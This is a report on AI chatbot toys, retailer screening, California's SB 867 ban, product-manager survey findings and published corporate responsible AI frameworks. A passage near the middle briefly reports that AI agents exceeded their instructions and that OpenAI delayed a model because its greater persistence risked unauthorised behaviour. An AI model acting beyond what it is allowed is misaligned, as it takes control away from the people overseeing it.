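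There is little evidence that these toys benefit children. Common Sense Media found that most parents want AI toys mainly for learning, but says its testers didn't find the benefits those parents expect. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in primary school classes learning English as a foreign language, and early research on college classes in which chatbots adapted lessons to each student. But the toys they tested used general-purpose chatbots, while researchers they cite want systems built for particular educational goals. The classroom results don't show whether the toys teach children anything.

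Evidence of long-term harm is also limited. Dana Suskind, quoted in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, thinks it "very plausible" that such toys weaken the creativity that pretend play builds, but says the developmental consequences are not yet known. PIRG's R.J. Cross doesn't expect a full answer until the first children to own the toys have grown up. Testers can check within an hour whether a toy bear will discuss knives, but they would need to follow children for years to learn how it affects their friendships.

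### Shops start to screen

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 498 violation notices for toys in the first half of 2025, 65 of them for too much lead, according to Murray and colleagues. The commission had no comparable standard for conversations with toys, and in late 2026 retailers began to fill part of that gap.

On 23 November, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 of these toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age range as 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it required outside sellers to obey the law. By 2 December, it was removing AI toys from unapproved brands and requiring sellers to get its approval first.

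Constantin reports that brands must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy law, get parents' consent where the law requires it, and let parents control a child's activity and data. TechSpot adds that toys must have content filters and let parents review and delete the data. Amazon now puts AI toys in the same screening tier as life jackets, car tyres and fire extinguishers.

Amazon has not explained who will check that the filters work. Depending on the product, a seller in this tier may have to carry extra liability insurance, send the goods to an outside laboratory or keep testing them. Insurance alone pays for an injury after it happens, though an insurer might require tests before covering a talking toy. Fairplay's Rachel Franz wants Amazon to make the process public and to involve experts in child development.

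Checking that a toy has a filter would achieve little, since Common Sense Media got many unsuitable replies from toys that all had guardrails. Amazon would learn more by asking toymakers for the evidence that Senator Blackburn's office requested from them, including the tests behind their claims that a toy suits its age group. Ideally, those tests would include hour-long spoken conversations between the toy and people who don't work for its maker.

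Amazon's approval of an AI toy also can't be permanent, because the toymaker or its supplier can later replace the model behind the toy without changing how it looks. With life jackets, a laboratory can test one and assume that the rest of the batch will float.

Walmart told Newsweek that it has controls to block AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Yet Walmart, like Target, Macy's and Amazon, removed the toy cat Pixie-Paw from its online shop only after NBC News had tested it. The certification may not have covered conversation, the controls may have missed the cat, or Walmart may have introduced them later.

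Amazon's first removals were broad. Fairplay's list of removed brands includes Alilo and GoLabs, but also Miko and Curio, whose toys stayed within their limits much better in PIRG's tests. Removing them all is defensible temporarily, while Amazon decides what to require. If the removals last, toymakers will gain nothing on Amazon by building safer toys, so the approval process needs to let the better ones back in.

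The screening also has gaps that Amazon can't close alone. In 2025, FoloToy sold Kumma through its own website and shipped it from China. Franz said that eBay had not followed Amazon and that a few AI toys had gotten past Amazon's screening. Amazon still allows AI companions for adults, so a seller might relabel a toy as one. The coalition had also asked the retailers to warn families who already own these toys and offer them refunds, which a rule about new listings doesn't address.

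### California's pause

A California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, keep one to sell, or offer one to a retailer. It defines a toy as any physical product designed, made or marketed for children under 16 to play with. The governor approved the law on 10 September 2026, and it expires on 1 January 2031. The text gives no starting date, but Giella reports that the ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a California law passed the year before.

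The first draft of California's SB 867 (California Senate, 2025) covered toys for children aged 12 and under. Legislators raised the limit to 18 and then settled on 16 (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). A less noticeable change to the definition of a toy may matter more. An earlier version defined a toy by what its manufacturer "designed or intended", which would have helped a seller who labelled a toy bear "16+" but advertised it for toddlers. The final text also covers products "marketed" for children.

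The definition of a companion chatbot is more open to dispute. The chatbot must give adaptive, human-like responses and be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A toymaker could argue that a robot that forgets everything between questions can't sustain a relationship, though a company that advertises its robot as a child's companion would have trouble making that argument. If courts accept it, the ban would push makers towards toys without memory, which are also harder to steer into inappropriate responses.

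The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about their game, and stand-alone voice assistants that don't form relationships with users. It covers only physical toys, so a child could still talk to a chatbot on a tablet.

Enforcement will probably depend on lawsuits, because selling a chatbot toy in California will carry civil liability, whereas selling a toy contaminated with a toxic substance is a crime. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) predicts cases seeking court orders, damages and lawyers' fees. A family could sue a large retailer more easily than a small company overseas, so retailers have a strong reason to comply. Amazon has said it won't sell these toys in California once the law applies, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

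The Reason Foundation objects that the law bans every such toy regardless of its safeguards, and would discourage the investment needed to make the toys safer. It is right about the ban, since the law makes no exception for a toy that passes a test. The effect on investment is more speculative, because companies can still develop toys elsewhere and sell them in other states, at least until New York's ban begins in February. The pause also restricts research, although it is meant to give lawmakers time to write standards. The law has no exemption for a Californian laboratory that wants to build an experimental toy, but researchers may still own and study toys from elsewhere, because the law forbids possession only with intent to sell or exchange.

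A bill in Pennsylvania proposes a three-year pause. The European Union's new toy safety rules require makers of connected toys to assess the risks to children's mental health, according to Constantin. The European approach lets careful toymakers stay in business, but it relies on makers to assess their own toys well.

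## Whether competition leaves staff the time and authority to review

Rules that rely on companies to assess their own products work only if someone at the company has the time to do the assessment and the authority to act on it. In many companies that person would be the product manager, who plans a feature, divides up the work and prepares it for release. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product jobs about what helps them use generative AI responsibly and what stops them. The study provides much more evidence about incentives and authority than about whether competitors cause the pressure these staff face.

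### What 303 product workers reported

The researchers recruited survey respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. About half were product managers, and most of the rest worked in product marketing, design or engineering. Respondents came from many industries, including IT (20%), manufacturing (16%) and retail (12%). The interviewees were all in the United States, and 80% worked in technology. Google funded the research.

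The most common problem, which 76.6% of respondents reported, was a lack of clarity about what responsible use looks like. Only 17.2% chose unclear expectations or relevance to their own role, the closest option to confusion about who is responsible. Most respondents therefore seem to have needed a description of good practice more than a clearer assignment of responsibility. Respondents also reported a lack of resources or tools (46.2%) and a lack of training (39.3%).

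Respondents could tick several problems, but 27.4% ticked "None", so at least 12 people must have reported both an unclear idea of responsibility and no problems. That number is small, but it suggests that some people answered carelessly.

About 37% named a lack of incentives as a problem. *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use* (Smith, 2025) adds that only 19% said they had any incentive for responsible use, and that incentives were often tied to shipping products and moving fast. Many people apparently had no incentive to work carefully but didn't see this as a problem, perhaps because they had never had a job that offered one.

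Smith and colleagues also asked which precautions people took:

| Precaution | Share who took it | Resources needed, in the researchers' view | More common where incentives were clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | Low | No clear link |
| Training in responsible AI | 42.6% | High | Yes |
| Asking about the model or its data | 38.3% | Low | Yes |
| Documenting data and models | 30.7% | Low | No clear link |
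| Methods for explaining the model's output | 30.4% | High | Yes |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% | High | Yes |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% | High | Yes |
| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 14.2% | High | Yes |

A further 19.8% took no precautions that they knew of. The question was about using AI tools at work in general, so the 14.2% figure for red teaming is not the share of companies that red team their AI features. Somebody who uses ChatGPT to summarise meetings has no particular reason to red team it. The share could be much higher among people building a chatbot for customers, but the published table combines everybody.

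### What a 14-fold increase in the odds means

The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of each precaution varied with four conditions at the respondent's company, after allowing for its size and industry. The conditions were leaders who had expressed a commitment to responsible AI, written principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives. The largest result was that respondents whose company had a policy had 14.44 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, compared with those whose company had none.

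The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, $p/(1-p)$. Suppose that somebody at a company without a policy has a 5% chance of doing adversarial testing. Multiplying the odds by 14.44 gives

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 14.44 \approx 0.76, \qquad p \approx \frac{0.76}{1 + 0.76} \approx 43\%.$$

Smith and colleagues describe the result as a 14.44-fold increase in likelihood, but that can't be right in general because it would turn 10% into 144%. The correct calculation turns 10% into about 62%.

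An increase from 5% to 43% would still be very large. But only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing, so the estimate is rough, and the researchers didn't show that the policies caused the testing. A company that already has a red team may write a policy to describe what the team does, or a cautious chief executive may ask for both a policy and testing. People who pay attention to AI safety may also be more likely to know that their company has a policy. The link between policies and auditing was much weaker. Having a policy was associated with 2.20 times the odds of auditing, which is roughly the difference between a 20% chance and a 35% chance.

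Leadership commitment and written principles were also associated with higher odds of all eight precautions in the table, and clear incentives with higher odds of six. Smith and colleagues conclude that individuals can take inexpensive precautions on their own, such as keeping private data out of a chatbot, but that audits and red teaming need money and approval from above. That is plausible, though all the answers are self-reported.

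Smith and colleagues count delaying a product among the actions that need an organisation's support, but their questionnaire didn't list it as a precaution, so they can't say how many respondents had ever delayed a launch. They also asked people to rate business pressures, "e.g., speed to market", as an obstacle on a scale from 1 to 5, but the paper doesn't report the ratings, which would be the study's most direct figures on whether haste is an obstacle.

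### How pressure reaches a product team

The interviews explain better than the survey how managers come to skip reviews. A product manager whom the researchers call Jae said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Suppose a hidden fault causes a public scandal in one launch out of 20. Of the managers who skip the review, 19 out of 20 will launch sooner and suffer no visible consequence. A manager who spends three weeks on the review and finds nothing will have delayed the launch with no visible benefit. Even managers who care about customers will notice that launching sooner helps people get promoted.

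Besides asking for more power to block launches, Jae also complained that companies stop people from shipping and then don't tell them how to proceed. A review without stated criteria for passing can delay a careful team as long as a careless one, and both will learn to avoid it.

Another interviewee, Peter, said there were so many teams and so much bureaucracy before a launch that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Smith and colleagues heard this mostly from people at larger, more specialised companies. Adding another review team could therefore make things worse if the product manager assumes, without checking, that the team has reviewed the feature. The same assumption arises between toymakers and their model suppliers, but it is much easier to correct inside a company, because Peter could ask his colleagues what they had approved.

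In earlier research, engineers and ethics staff described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product launches. The managers in this study saw themselves as "guardrails", people who uphold standards set by senior executives. If engineers leave the decision to the product manager, and the product manager leaves it to an executive who never hears about the problem, nobody decides. A company can avoid this by naming one person who must approve each launch and making sure bad test results reach that person.

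Executives also affect what people are willing to say. Arjun, another product manager, said that when leaders make clear they want care, everyone else is freer "to say the thing they're worried about". Jack wanted leaders to go further and measure employees partly on responsibility. Some companies had built responsibility into routine work. Michael described a tool in which product managers record where data came from and on what terms. Once the request is approved, the product's record carries an approval number that security, compliance or accounting staff can check. The tool covers data rather than what a chatbot tells customers, but a company could keep a similar record of test conversations.

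A company with no rivals could put the same pressure on its staff, for example by tying promotion to launches because its executives want growth. Inexperience is a separate cause of weak review. Jae said that many people don't know what to test or even how to think about the risk, and Jack complained that suppliers don't disclose enough about how they built their models. An extra month would do little for a team that doesn't know how to use it, though training would help. A team that knows how to test but has only three days needs a later launch date.

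### Schedules and executives' statements

A short schedule is weak evidence that competition shortens reviews. Snap released My AI less than two months after first considering a chatbot, but it might have hurried to please subscribers even without a rival.

The Washington Post, by contrast, had plenty of time to review its AI podcasts, but the result was poor. It ran three rounds of tests and learned that most of the scripts failed. It had this time despite competitive pressure. Tani reports that the Post had lost many subscribers, that The New York Times had outperformed it in podcasts, and that Yahoo released essentially the same AI podcast product in the same week.

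The newsroom seems to have lacked authority, and more time would not have helped without a veto. The product review team recommended the release, while the people responsible for the paper's accuracy could only complain about it. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and an editor wrote that "if we were serious we would pull this tool immediately".

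Other news organisations faced the same loss of readers to chatbots and mostly kept AI behind the scenes or had people check what it wrote. The New York Times gave its staff AI tools but restricted their use. So competition may have given the Post a motive to hurry, but the company still had a choice. A product executive at a rival defended the Post by saying that personalisation is one of the features users request most often. If so, the Post may have been responding to its customers as much as to Yahoo.

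In a 2025 memo, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, told employees that the company should act fast and accept "occasional small hits on quality" because waiting could mean missing its chance, Fortune reported. Employees could also expect the company to grade their use of AI in performance reviews. This rewards them for using AI, but a manager could score well without checking what the AI produced.

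Duolingo's other statements are more careful. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying it has "rigorous quality standards" to keep content safe and accurate and that its learning experts guide the work. After a backlash, von Ahn wrote in a second memo that AI should speed up work "at the same or better level of quality" (excerpted in Willison, 2025). Mathews, in *Duolingo Is Now an AI First Company*, reports that the company ranks quality first, speed second and budget third.

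That ranking is hard to reconcile with accepting hits on quality to move faster, unless the hits really are small. In a language lesson they often will be, since a clumsy Spanish sentence does little damage and Duolingo can correct it the next day. The memo also contains no claim that a competitor was about to overtake the company. Its stated reason was that people couldn't write the "massive amount of content" that Duolingo needed. The memo is strong evidence that executives knowingly trade quality for speed, but weaker evidence that rivals make them do it.

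### Cuts to responsible AI teams

Several technology companies cut the teams that might have resisted a hasty launch. Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in new products, by September 2022. That was about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the race to add chatbots can't explain the decision. Fortune (2022) connected it to cost-cutting that followed Meta's first fall in revenue since going public and a drop of more than half in its share price that year.

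Twitter cut its responsible AI team in November 2022, when Elon Musk took over and dismissed about three-quarters of the staff. Former employees said the team knew this was coming and hurried to publish months of research first, according to Fortune (2023). The change of owner explains this cut better than competition does. Twitch, the video streaming service, also cut its responsible AI team. In a news report that Prasashan reposted, a former employee called this "very much a step back", though such cuts were often part of wider cost-cutting, according to the same report.

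Microsoft's case fits the competition theory best. In early 2023 the company eliminated its ethics and society team as part of about 10,000 job cuts. The team had been identifying risks in Microsoft's plans to quickly add OpenAI's technology to its products, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. Fortune (2023) offered two explanations, a fashion for layoffs and an "A.I. arms race", and public information doesn't show which mattered more. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets policy, and its AI red team, so it still reviewed products, but it lost a group that helped product teams apply the policies.

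Companies also move such teams without shrinking them. The Decoder reported that Meta later split its Responsible AI team and sent most of the staff to the group building generative AI, which a spokesman said would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". Google, by contrast, is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of its DeepMind laboratory and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team will lose access and independence. Reviewers who sit with engineers hear about a feature early but may report to the person who wants to launch it. Reviewers in a policy department are less likely to report to that person but may not see the feature until it is nearly finished. Knowing whether either team can stop a launch would be more useful than knowing where its members sit.

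Most of these companies build their own large models, so they are only a comparison for retailers and toymakers, many of which never had a responsible AI team to cut. Layoffs in neighbouring fields can also mislead. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) is about content moderation. The number of moderators doesn't show how many people test TikTok's AI features, though having fewer moderators may be bad for its users. Similarly, the growth of Snap's trust and safety team didn't show how many people had tested My AI.

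### Launches that companies held back

Competition does not always stop companies from delaying a feature. Mattel announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2025 and expected to announce a first product by the end of the year. In December it confirmed that it would miss that date and had nothing planned for the holiday season, according to Axios' *Mattel's collaboration with OpenAI won't emerge this year* (2025). Smaller toymakers were selling chatbot toys that Christmas, without competition from Mattel.

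Mattel didn't give a reason for the delay, so internal review may not have caused it. Axios linked the delay to greater scrutiny of how AI interacts with teenagers and to failures in other companies' toys. Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025) thanked Mattel for hearing its coalition's concerns, as a campaign group could be expected to do. MediaPost noted that a famous brand would struggle to advertise an AI product while hundreds of lawsuits about technology, self-harm and suicide are under way. The product may also not have been ready. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart if they had a dated test report that recommended waiting, but Mattel has no obligation to publish one.

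OpenAI, a supplier, provided a clearer example in September 2026 when it delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

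Here staff objected, a named executive gave the reason, and the company waited, despite being in one of the most competitive businesses in the world. But it stood to lose less by waiting because its rivals might wait too. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and its chief executive and other industry leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. A toymaker with a Christmas deadline and 1,500 competitors in China can't count on its rivals to wait.

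### Why an established brand might wait

The best argument that competition leaves room for review is that companies also compete for trust. A company gains financially from another week of review if

$$\Delta p \times L > c,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of a damaging public failure, $L$ is what the failure would cost the company and $c$ is the cost of launching a week later. Suppose that the extra week reduces the chance of a scandal from 3% to 2% and costs $100,000. A famous brand that would lose $50 million in a scandal gains $500,000 from the week, so it should wait. A startup worth $2 million can't lose more than that, so the week is worth at most $20,000 to its owners and they will launch.

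Competition raises $c$, and a valuable reputation raises $L$. This fits the fact that little-known brands put their toys on sale before Mattel, which appealed to "more than 80 years of earned trust" in its announcement (Mattel (2025)). It also fits the caution of most news organisations, whose business depends on readers believing them.

Customers can also punish poor quality after a launch. Klarna, a payments company, had boasted about its customer service chatbot and said it hadn't hired anyone for a year. Its chief executive then said that the chatbot's "lower quality" meant the company would start hiring again, according to Fortune's report on Duolingo. Backlash led Duolingo to issue a second memo within weeks, though Willison couldn't tell whether the critics were a real threat to the business or a loud minority. Duolingo also tried to reassure people about jobs in the second memo, so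 it isn't clear how much of the anger was about the quality of the lessons.

But a reputation hasn't reliably produced careful launches. Apple, Snap and The Washington Post were all well known when their AI features failed in public. $c$ can also be high for a large company. If a week's delay costs $1 million instead of $100,000, the famous brand in the example will launch as quickly as the startup. The calculation also includes only harm to the company. If a customer never discovers that an answer about a refund was false, the company loses nothing and may even save money.

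Calling the feature experimental, as Snap did, or a beta, as the Post did, can also lower $L$ without making the product safer. Such a label is honest and may lead some customers to check the output, but it also makes a failure less embarrassing, which reduces the company's financial incentive to spend another week looking for faults.

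## What published responsible AI frameworks commit companies to

A company can also try to earn trust by publishing a responsible AI framework, a set of principles and procedures for building and using AI. Critics call such documents publicity. Defenders say that careful employees can cite a public promise and regulators can enforce it. Which view is right depends largely on how specific the promise is.

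Six organisations with AI features for consumers have published enough to compare. Grammarly's *Our commitment to the responsible innovation and development of AI* is the most detailed. Walmart's *Digital Trust* sets out the retailer's principles for data and AI, and Pinterest's *Responsible AI* describes the work of a research team at the image-sharing app. Snap's promises are spread over several pages. Khan Academy, an educational non-profit, has explained how it rates the risks of Khanmigo, its tutoring chatbot. Duolingo's main document is Burstein's *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (2025), which the company wrote for its English exam, not its language lessons.

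Four of the six companies have used OpenAI's models. Pinterest builds many of its own, and Walmart's page doesn't identify the model behind Sparky, its shopping assistant.

### Seven questions for six organisations

An organisation marked "no answer found" in the tables may have a rule that it keeps private or has published elsewhere, so the label doesn't mean that it refuses to answer or does nothing.

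| | Who reviews a feature? | Who can stop it? | Do the rules cover rented models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | The responsible AI team, for every feature | No launch without the recommended fixes, but no named approver | Yes, with yearly reviews of suppliers |
| Snap | Privacy review for every product, and several teams for safety | No answer found | By implication, as part of "AI-powered features" |
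| Walmart | Dedicated teams, with risk evaluation for higher-impact systems | No answer found in the current text | By implication, as part of the systems it deploys |
| Pinterest | The responsible AI team, working with product teams | No answer found | By implication, as part of "all generative features" |
| Khan Academy | No answer found | No answer found | Yes, for Khanmigo |
| Duolingo's English test | No answer found | No answer found | By implication, since the test has used OpenAI's models |

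| | What tests do the rules require? | Does it publish results? | How do users report problems? | Does anyone outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | Red teaming, automated measures and human evaluation | An account of gender bias in autocorrect, but no failure rates found | A flag in the product, and a support team | An auditor of its management system |
| Snap | Safety review of the prompts behind its AI Lenses, and tests for bias | One failure rate for My AI, but no red-team findings | A reporting tool | Outside hackers for image models |
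| Walmart | "Assessing and testing" before deployment, with no methods given | No answer found | A process for data incidents, but none found for bad AI replies | No answer found |
| Pinterest | Red teaming and its own evaluation methods | No answer found | No answer found | No answer found |
| Khan Academy | A risk rating for new features | An overall rating of "medium", but no failure rates found | No answer found | Common Sense Media, with Khan Academy's help |
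| Duolingo's English test | Evaluation against four principles | Evidence on the exam's validity and fairness | No answer found | Yes for testing standards, but only an internal check against its AI standards |

Grammarly makes the strongest promise about reviewers' authority over launches. Its responsible AI team gives each feature a risk category, and "launches are not approved unless the recommended mitigations are implemented". The page doesn't explain what happens if the reviewers think no fix would be enough. By comparison, Snap promises to vet and test products with outside experts "until they are ready to be deployed", which leaves open who decides that a product is ready.

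Walmart's *Our Responsible AI Pledge* (2023) committed the company to regular evaluations for bias and to measuring how satisfied customers were with its AI. Walmart's current page is vaguer. It mentions neither the pledge nor bias, and each of its four principles begins with "We seek to". But the principles usefully add testing systems before deployment. Customers can't tell whether Walmart still considers itself bound by the pledge.

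Walmart had a body that could refuse a project. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that an AI steering committee approved promising projects, though its purpose wasn't "to put the brakes on". Its co-chair said the committee heard about new suppliers and uses partly "to run fast". An older Walmart page, *Responsible Use of Data and Technology*, says the lawyer in charge of the ethical AI team reported to the chief legal officer. This reporting line gave the team some independence from product managers, but not necessarily any power over them.

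Pinterest describes a review process for all its generative features, but it is evidently still building parts of that process. In a job advertisement, *Principal Product Manager AI Compliance*, the company asks the new manager to expand "governance workflows and inventories". Inventories matter because reviewers can't review a feature they don't know about.

Duolingo's standards for its exam cover validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. According to Duolingo's technical manual for the exam, more than 4,800 academic programmes accept the results. Universities could stop accepting an unreliable exam, which gives Duolingo a strong commercial reason to be careful with it. Learners using the ordinary lessons have much less influence, which may be why Duolingo published detailed standards for the exam but accepts small losses of quality elsewhere.

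Other well-known companies have published less about how they review their own features. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* is mainly about what other people do with AI, such as uploading music that imitates a real singer. Canva, a design company, announced prompt filters, output checks and a way to report bad results, according to Plagiarism Today's *Canva Launches New Suite of AI-Powered Design Tools*. These safeguards are built into a product and don't establish who reviews the next one. When Mattel announced its work with OpenAI, it promised an emphasis on "innovation, privacy, and safety" but didn't describe a review process.

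A company may also do more than its framework describes. In a September 2023 talk, *Building Generative AI Products Responsibly at Snap Inc*, Snap employees Arbisser and Calatrava described how the company analysed and corrected the output of generative models. They pointed out that older methods of looking for bias relied on objective measures of performance, which free-form text lacks. Snap's public principles don't include this level of detail.

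Customers learn more when a company states the limits of its commitments than when it says nothing, even if they dislike those limits. Snowflake, which sells data software to businesses, applies its principles to the AI features and models it develops. Where a feature uses another company's model, Snowflake encourages customers to read that company's principles as well. None of the six organisations explicitly refuses in its statements to publish test results.

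### What NIST and ISO ask of a deploying company

Many frameworks draw on two general ones. NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack* summarises its four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. For a retailer with a shopping assistant, they would mean roughly the following:

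- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the assistant and which rules apply to it.
- **Map:** write down what the assistant is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test it before launch and monitor it afterwards.
- **Manage:** fix or reduce the risks, and plan what to do when something fails.

NIST added a profile for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for each. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination. Another arises from components that a company gets from others, so a retailer following the profile has to manage the risks of a model it rents. The profile also recommends testing before deployment and sharing information about incidents, but it doesn't set a failure rate at which the retailer should cancel the launch.

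Companies can be audited against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and routines a company uses to control its AI. Anthropic, which is certified under the standard, lists testing and monitoring, transparency towards users, and established responsibilities among the main elements. A company that deploys AI also has to manage its suppliers, audit itself and assess how its AI could affect people.

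Grammarly (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate in April 2025. According to The Core Solution's *Why Grammarly's ISO 42001 Certification Matters*, the accredited firm Mastermind did the audit. The certificate is good evidence that Grammarly had a review system and that outsiders had examined it, which is more than most deploying companies can offer. An auditor may also notice problems such as a risk assessment that nobody has updated since the supplier changed the model.

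The auditor certifies the management system, not each reply or feature, so Grammarly claimed too much when it announced that compliance showed its AI to be "trustworthy and reliable". Suppose a company releases 50 features a year and the auditor examines the records of ten, chosen at random. Each feature then has a 20% chance of being examined. Even the records of an examined feature may show that the company followed its procedure but made a poor decision.

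A certificate also has a stated scope. IBM, for instance, obtained one for the management system behind its Granite language models. A retailer's shopping assistant would not be certified just because it used a Granite model. Customers who see a certificate should ask which products it covers and when the auditor last visited.

### Promises compared with known failures

Grammarly launched Expert Review, the feature that attached writers' names to AI feedback without their permission, in August 2025, Engadget reported. When Grammarly announced its certificate four months earlier, it already claimed to assess AI-specific risks and test new features extensively before releasing them.

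If the reviewers accepted the feature's disclaimer as a sufficient fix, Grammarly would have kept its promise to implement the recommended mitigations, even though the mitigation was inadequate. The reviewers may also never have seen the feature. Lawsuit records might eventually show what happened, but the certificate can't, because Grammarly earned it before the launch. Auditors normally return about once a year, so their next visit may well have come after Grammarly disabled the feature in March 2026.

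Grammarly's framework may also have directed attention to the wrong people. Most of its promises protect users by securing their data, letting them reject suggestions and filtering harmful text. The people who objected to Expert Review were the writers it named, many of whom may never have used Grammarly. The framework's risk assessment does include a feature's "overall implications", which is broad enough to cover them, but a direct question about people who don't use the product would have been harder to overlook.

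Snap's statements are hard to reconcile with the history of My AI. In April 2024, Snap wrote that its AI features "have always undergone strict review". Yet the ICO called the risk assessments in My AI's first four DPIAs "cursory", though Snap said it kept more detailed ones in internal documents. In its safety principles, Snap also promises to consider teenagers and age suitability at every stage of design, but My AI gained its age signal only after launch. The principles are undated, so Snap may not have broken them. It may have written them later, based on what it learned from My AI.

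Khan Academy released Khanmigo in March 2023, weeks after Snap released My AI, and also used an OpenAI model. Khan Academy estimated that its safeguards would reduce the likelihood and impact of safety problems to medium, the same level Snap said it had meant to record for teenagers. Khan Academy later reported that its estimate was right, and that most inappropriate use came from children testing the limits, who quickly moved on when the software flagged a message and stopped the conversation.

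Common Sense Media praised Khan Academy for considering risks at the start of every project, sharing detailed information with its reviewers, and using NIST's framework to guide Khanmigo's development. Its review of My AI found "significant risks" and criticised the chatbot for being always available and quick to agree. The contrast offers only limited support for frameworks, because a maths tutor has a much narrower job than a chatbot that acts as a friend, and Khan Academy, as a non-profit, has less reason to maximise the time that children spend talking to its product.

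### What surveys of many companies found

The largest survey suggests that detailed public frameworks are unusual. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers collected public documents such as annual reports and privacy policies, and had a language model extract answers to a standard set of questions. They instructed the model to record an answer only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

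| What companies reported | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| Alignment with a named governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

More than three times as many companies reported having an AI strategy as reported a policy on human oversight. Of the 836 companies that reported some impact assessment, 28.7% also reported a human oversight policy.

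Very few companies publicly cited the two general frameworks. Of nearly 3,000 companies, 13% named any framework. Of those, 12% (about 46 companies) cited NIST's and 10% (about 39) cited ISO/IEC standards.

These figures measure what companies disclose, so actual practice could be better. The researchers sensibly recorded missing answers as "insufficient information" instead of "no". Mistakes by the language model could also distort the smallest figures. If it wrongly recorded a register at 1% of the companies without one, those errors would account for more than a third of the 2.7%.

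The sample was also not random, because Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO gave more places to sectors where they judged AI riskier for workers and human rights, and then favoured large companies. About 14% of the sample came from the two consumer goods and services sectors, and many of the companies don't sell chatbots to the public. The survey counts a company as "small" if its stock market value is below $2 billion, so readers can infer almost nothing from the results about very small businesses, such as a three-person toymaker.

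The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social effects, studies 200 influential technology companies. In September 2024 it found that 71 of them had published AI principles, up from 52 a year earlier (*Plugging the AI transparency gap*, 2025). The number with formal structures such as an AI ethics committee rose from 19 to 41 over roughly the same period. However, the Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reported that none of the 200 had provided evidence of comprehensive human rights impact assessments for the AI they develop, buy or use.

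That is a demanding standard, and a company could fail it even if it tests its chatbot thoroughly. Many of the 200 companies make chips or run telephone networks. Even so, the Alliance and the Thomson Reuters Foundation used different samples and methods, and both found that companies publish principles much more readily than evidence that they follow them.

### Publicity, leverage or both

A framework that serves as publicity can still help reviewers. If a company gains customers by promising that no feature will launch without the recommended fixes, its reviewers can quote that promise to a manager who is in a hurry to launch. A commitment that begins "we seek to" is much less useful to them. There is no public example of staff at any of the six organisations using a framework to stop a launch, though successful objections would probably stay private. The product workers surveyed by Smith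 and colleagues reported more testing where their company had an AI policy, but the policy may not have been the cause.

Investors have had some success in getting companies to publish AI principles. A coalition convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance approached 44 technology companies from September 2022, and 19 of them published their first principles within about a year and a half. Some acknowledged that the coalition had prompted or hastened their decision. Others might have published anyway, since principles were becoming common and ChatGPT appeared two months after the campaign began. The Alliance acknowledges that companies still give few details of how they apply their principles. The coalition now also asks about governance and impact assessments. Of the 76 companies it has tracked since 2022, 24 have not responded to it at all.

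Regulators can do more than investors when a company breaks a specific promise. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Snapchat of deceiving users in its marketing about whether their messages disappeared. Snap settled by agreeing to run a privacy programme, with independent monitoring for 20 years. Snap's chief executive told US senators in written answers that the programme involves reviews of features before launch (Spiegel, 2024). The settlement therefore led to a review duty that the FTC can enforce.

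That duty was already in force when Snap launched My AI, but it did not prevent the cursory assessments. The settlement was enforceable, but it concerned privacy, so it didn't necessarily require Snap to test what the chatbot would tell a teenager about alcohol.

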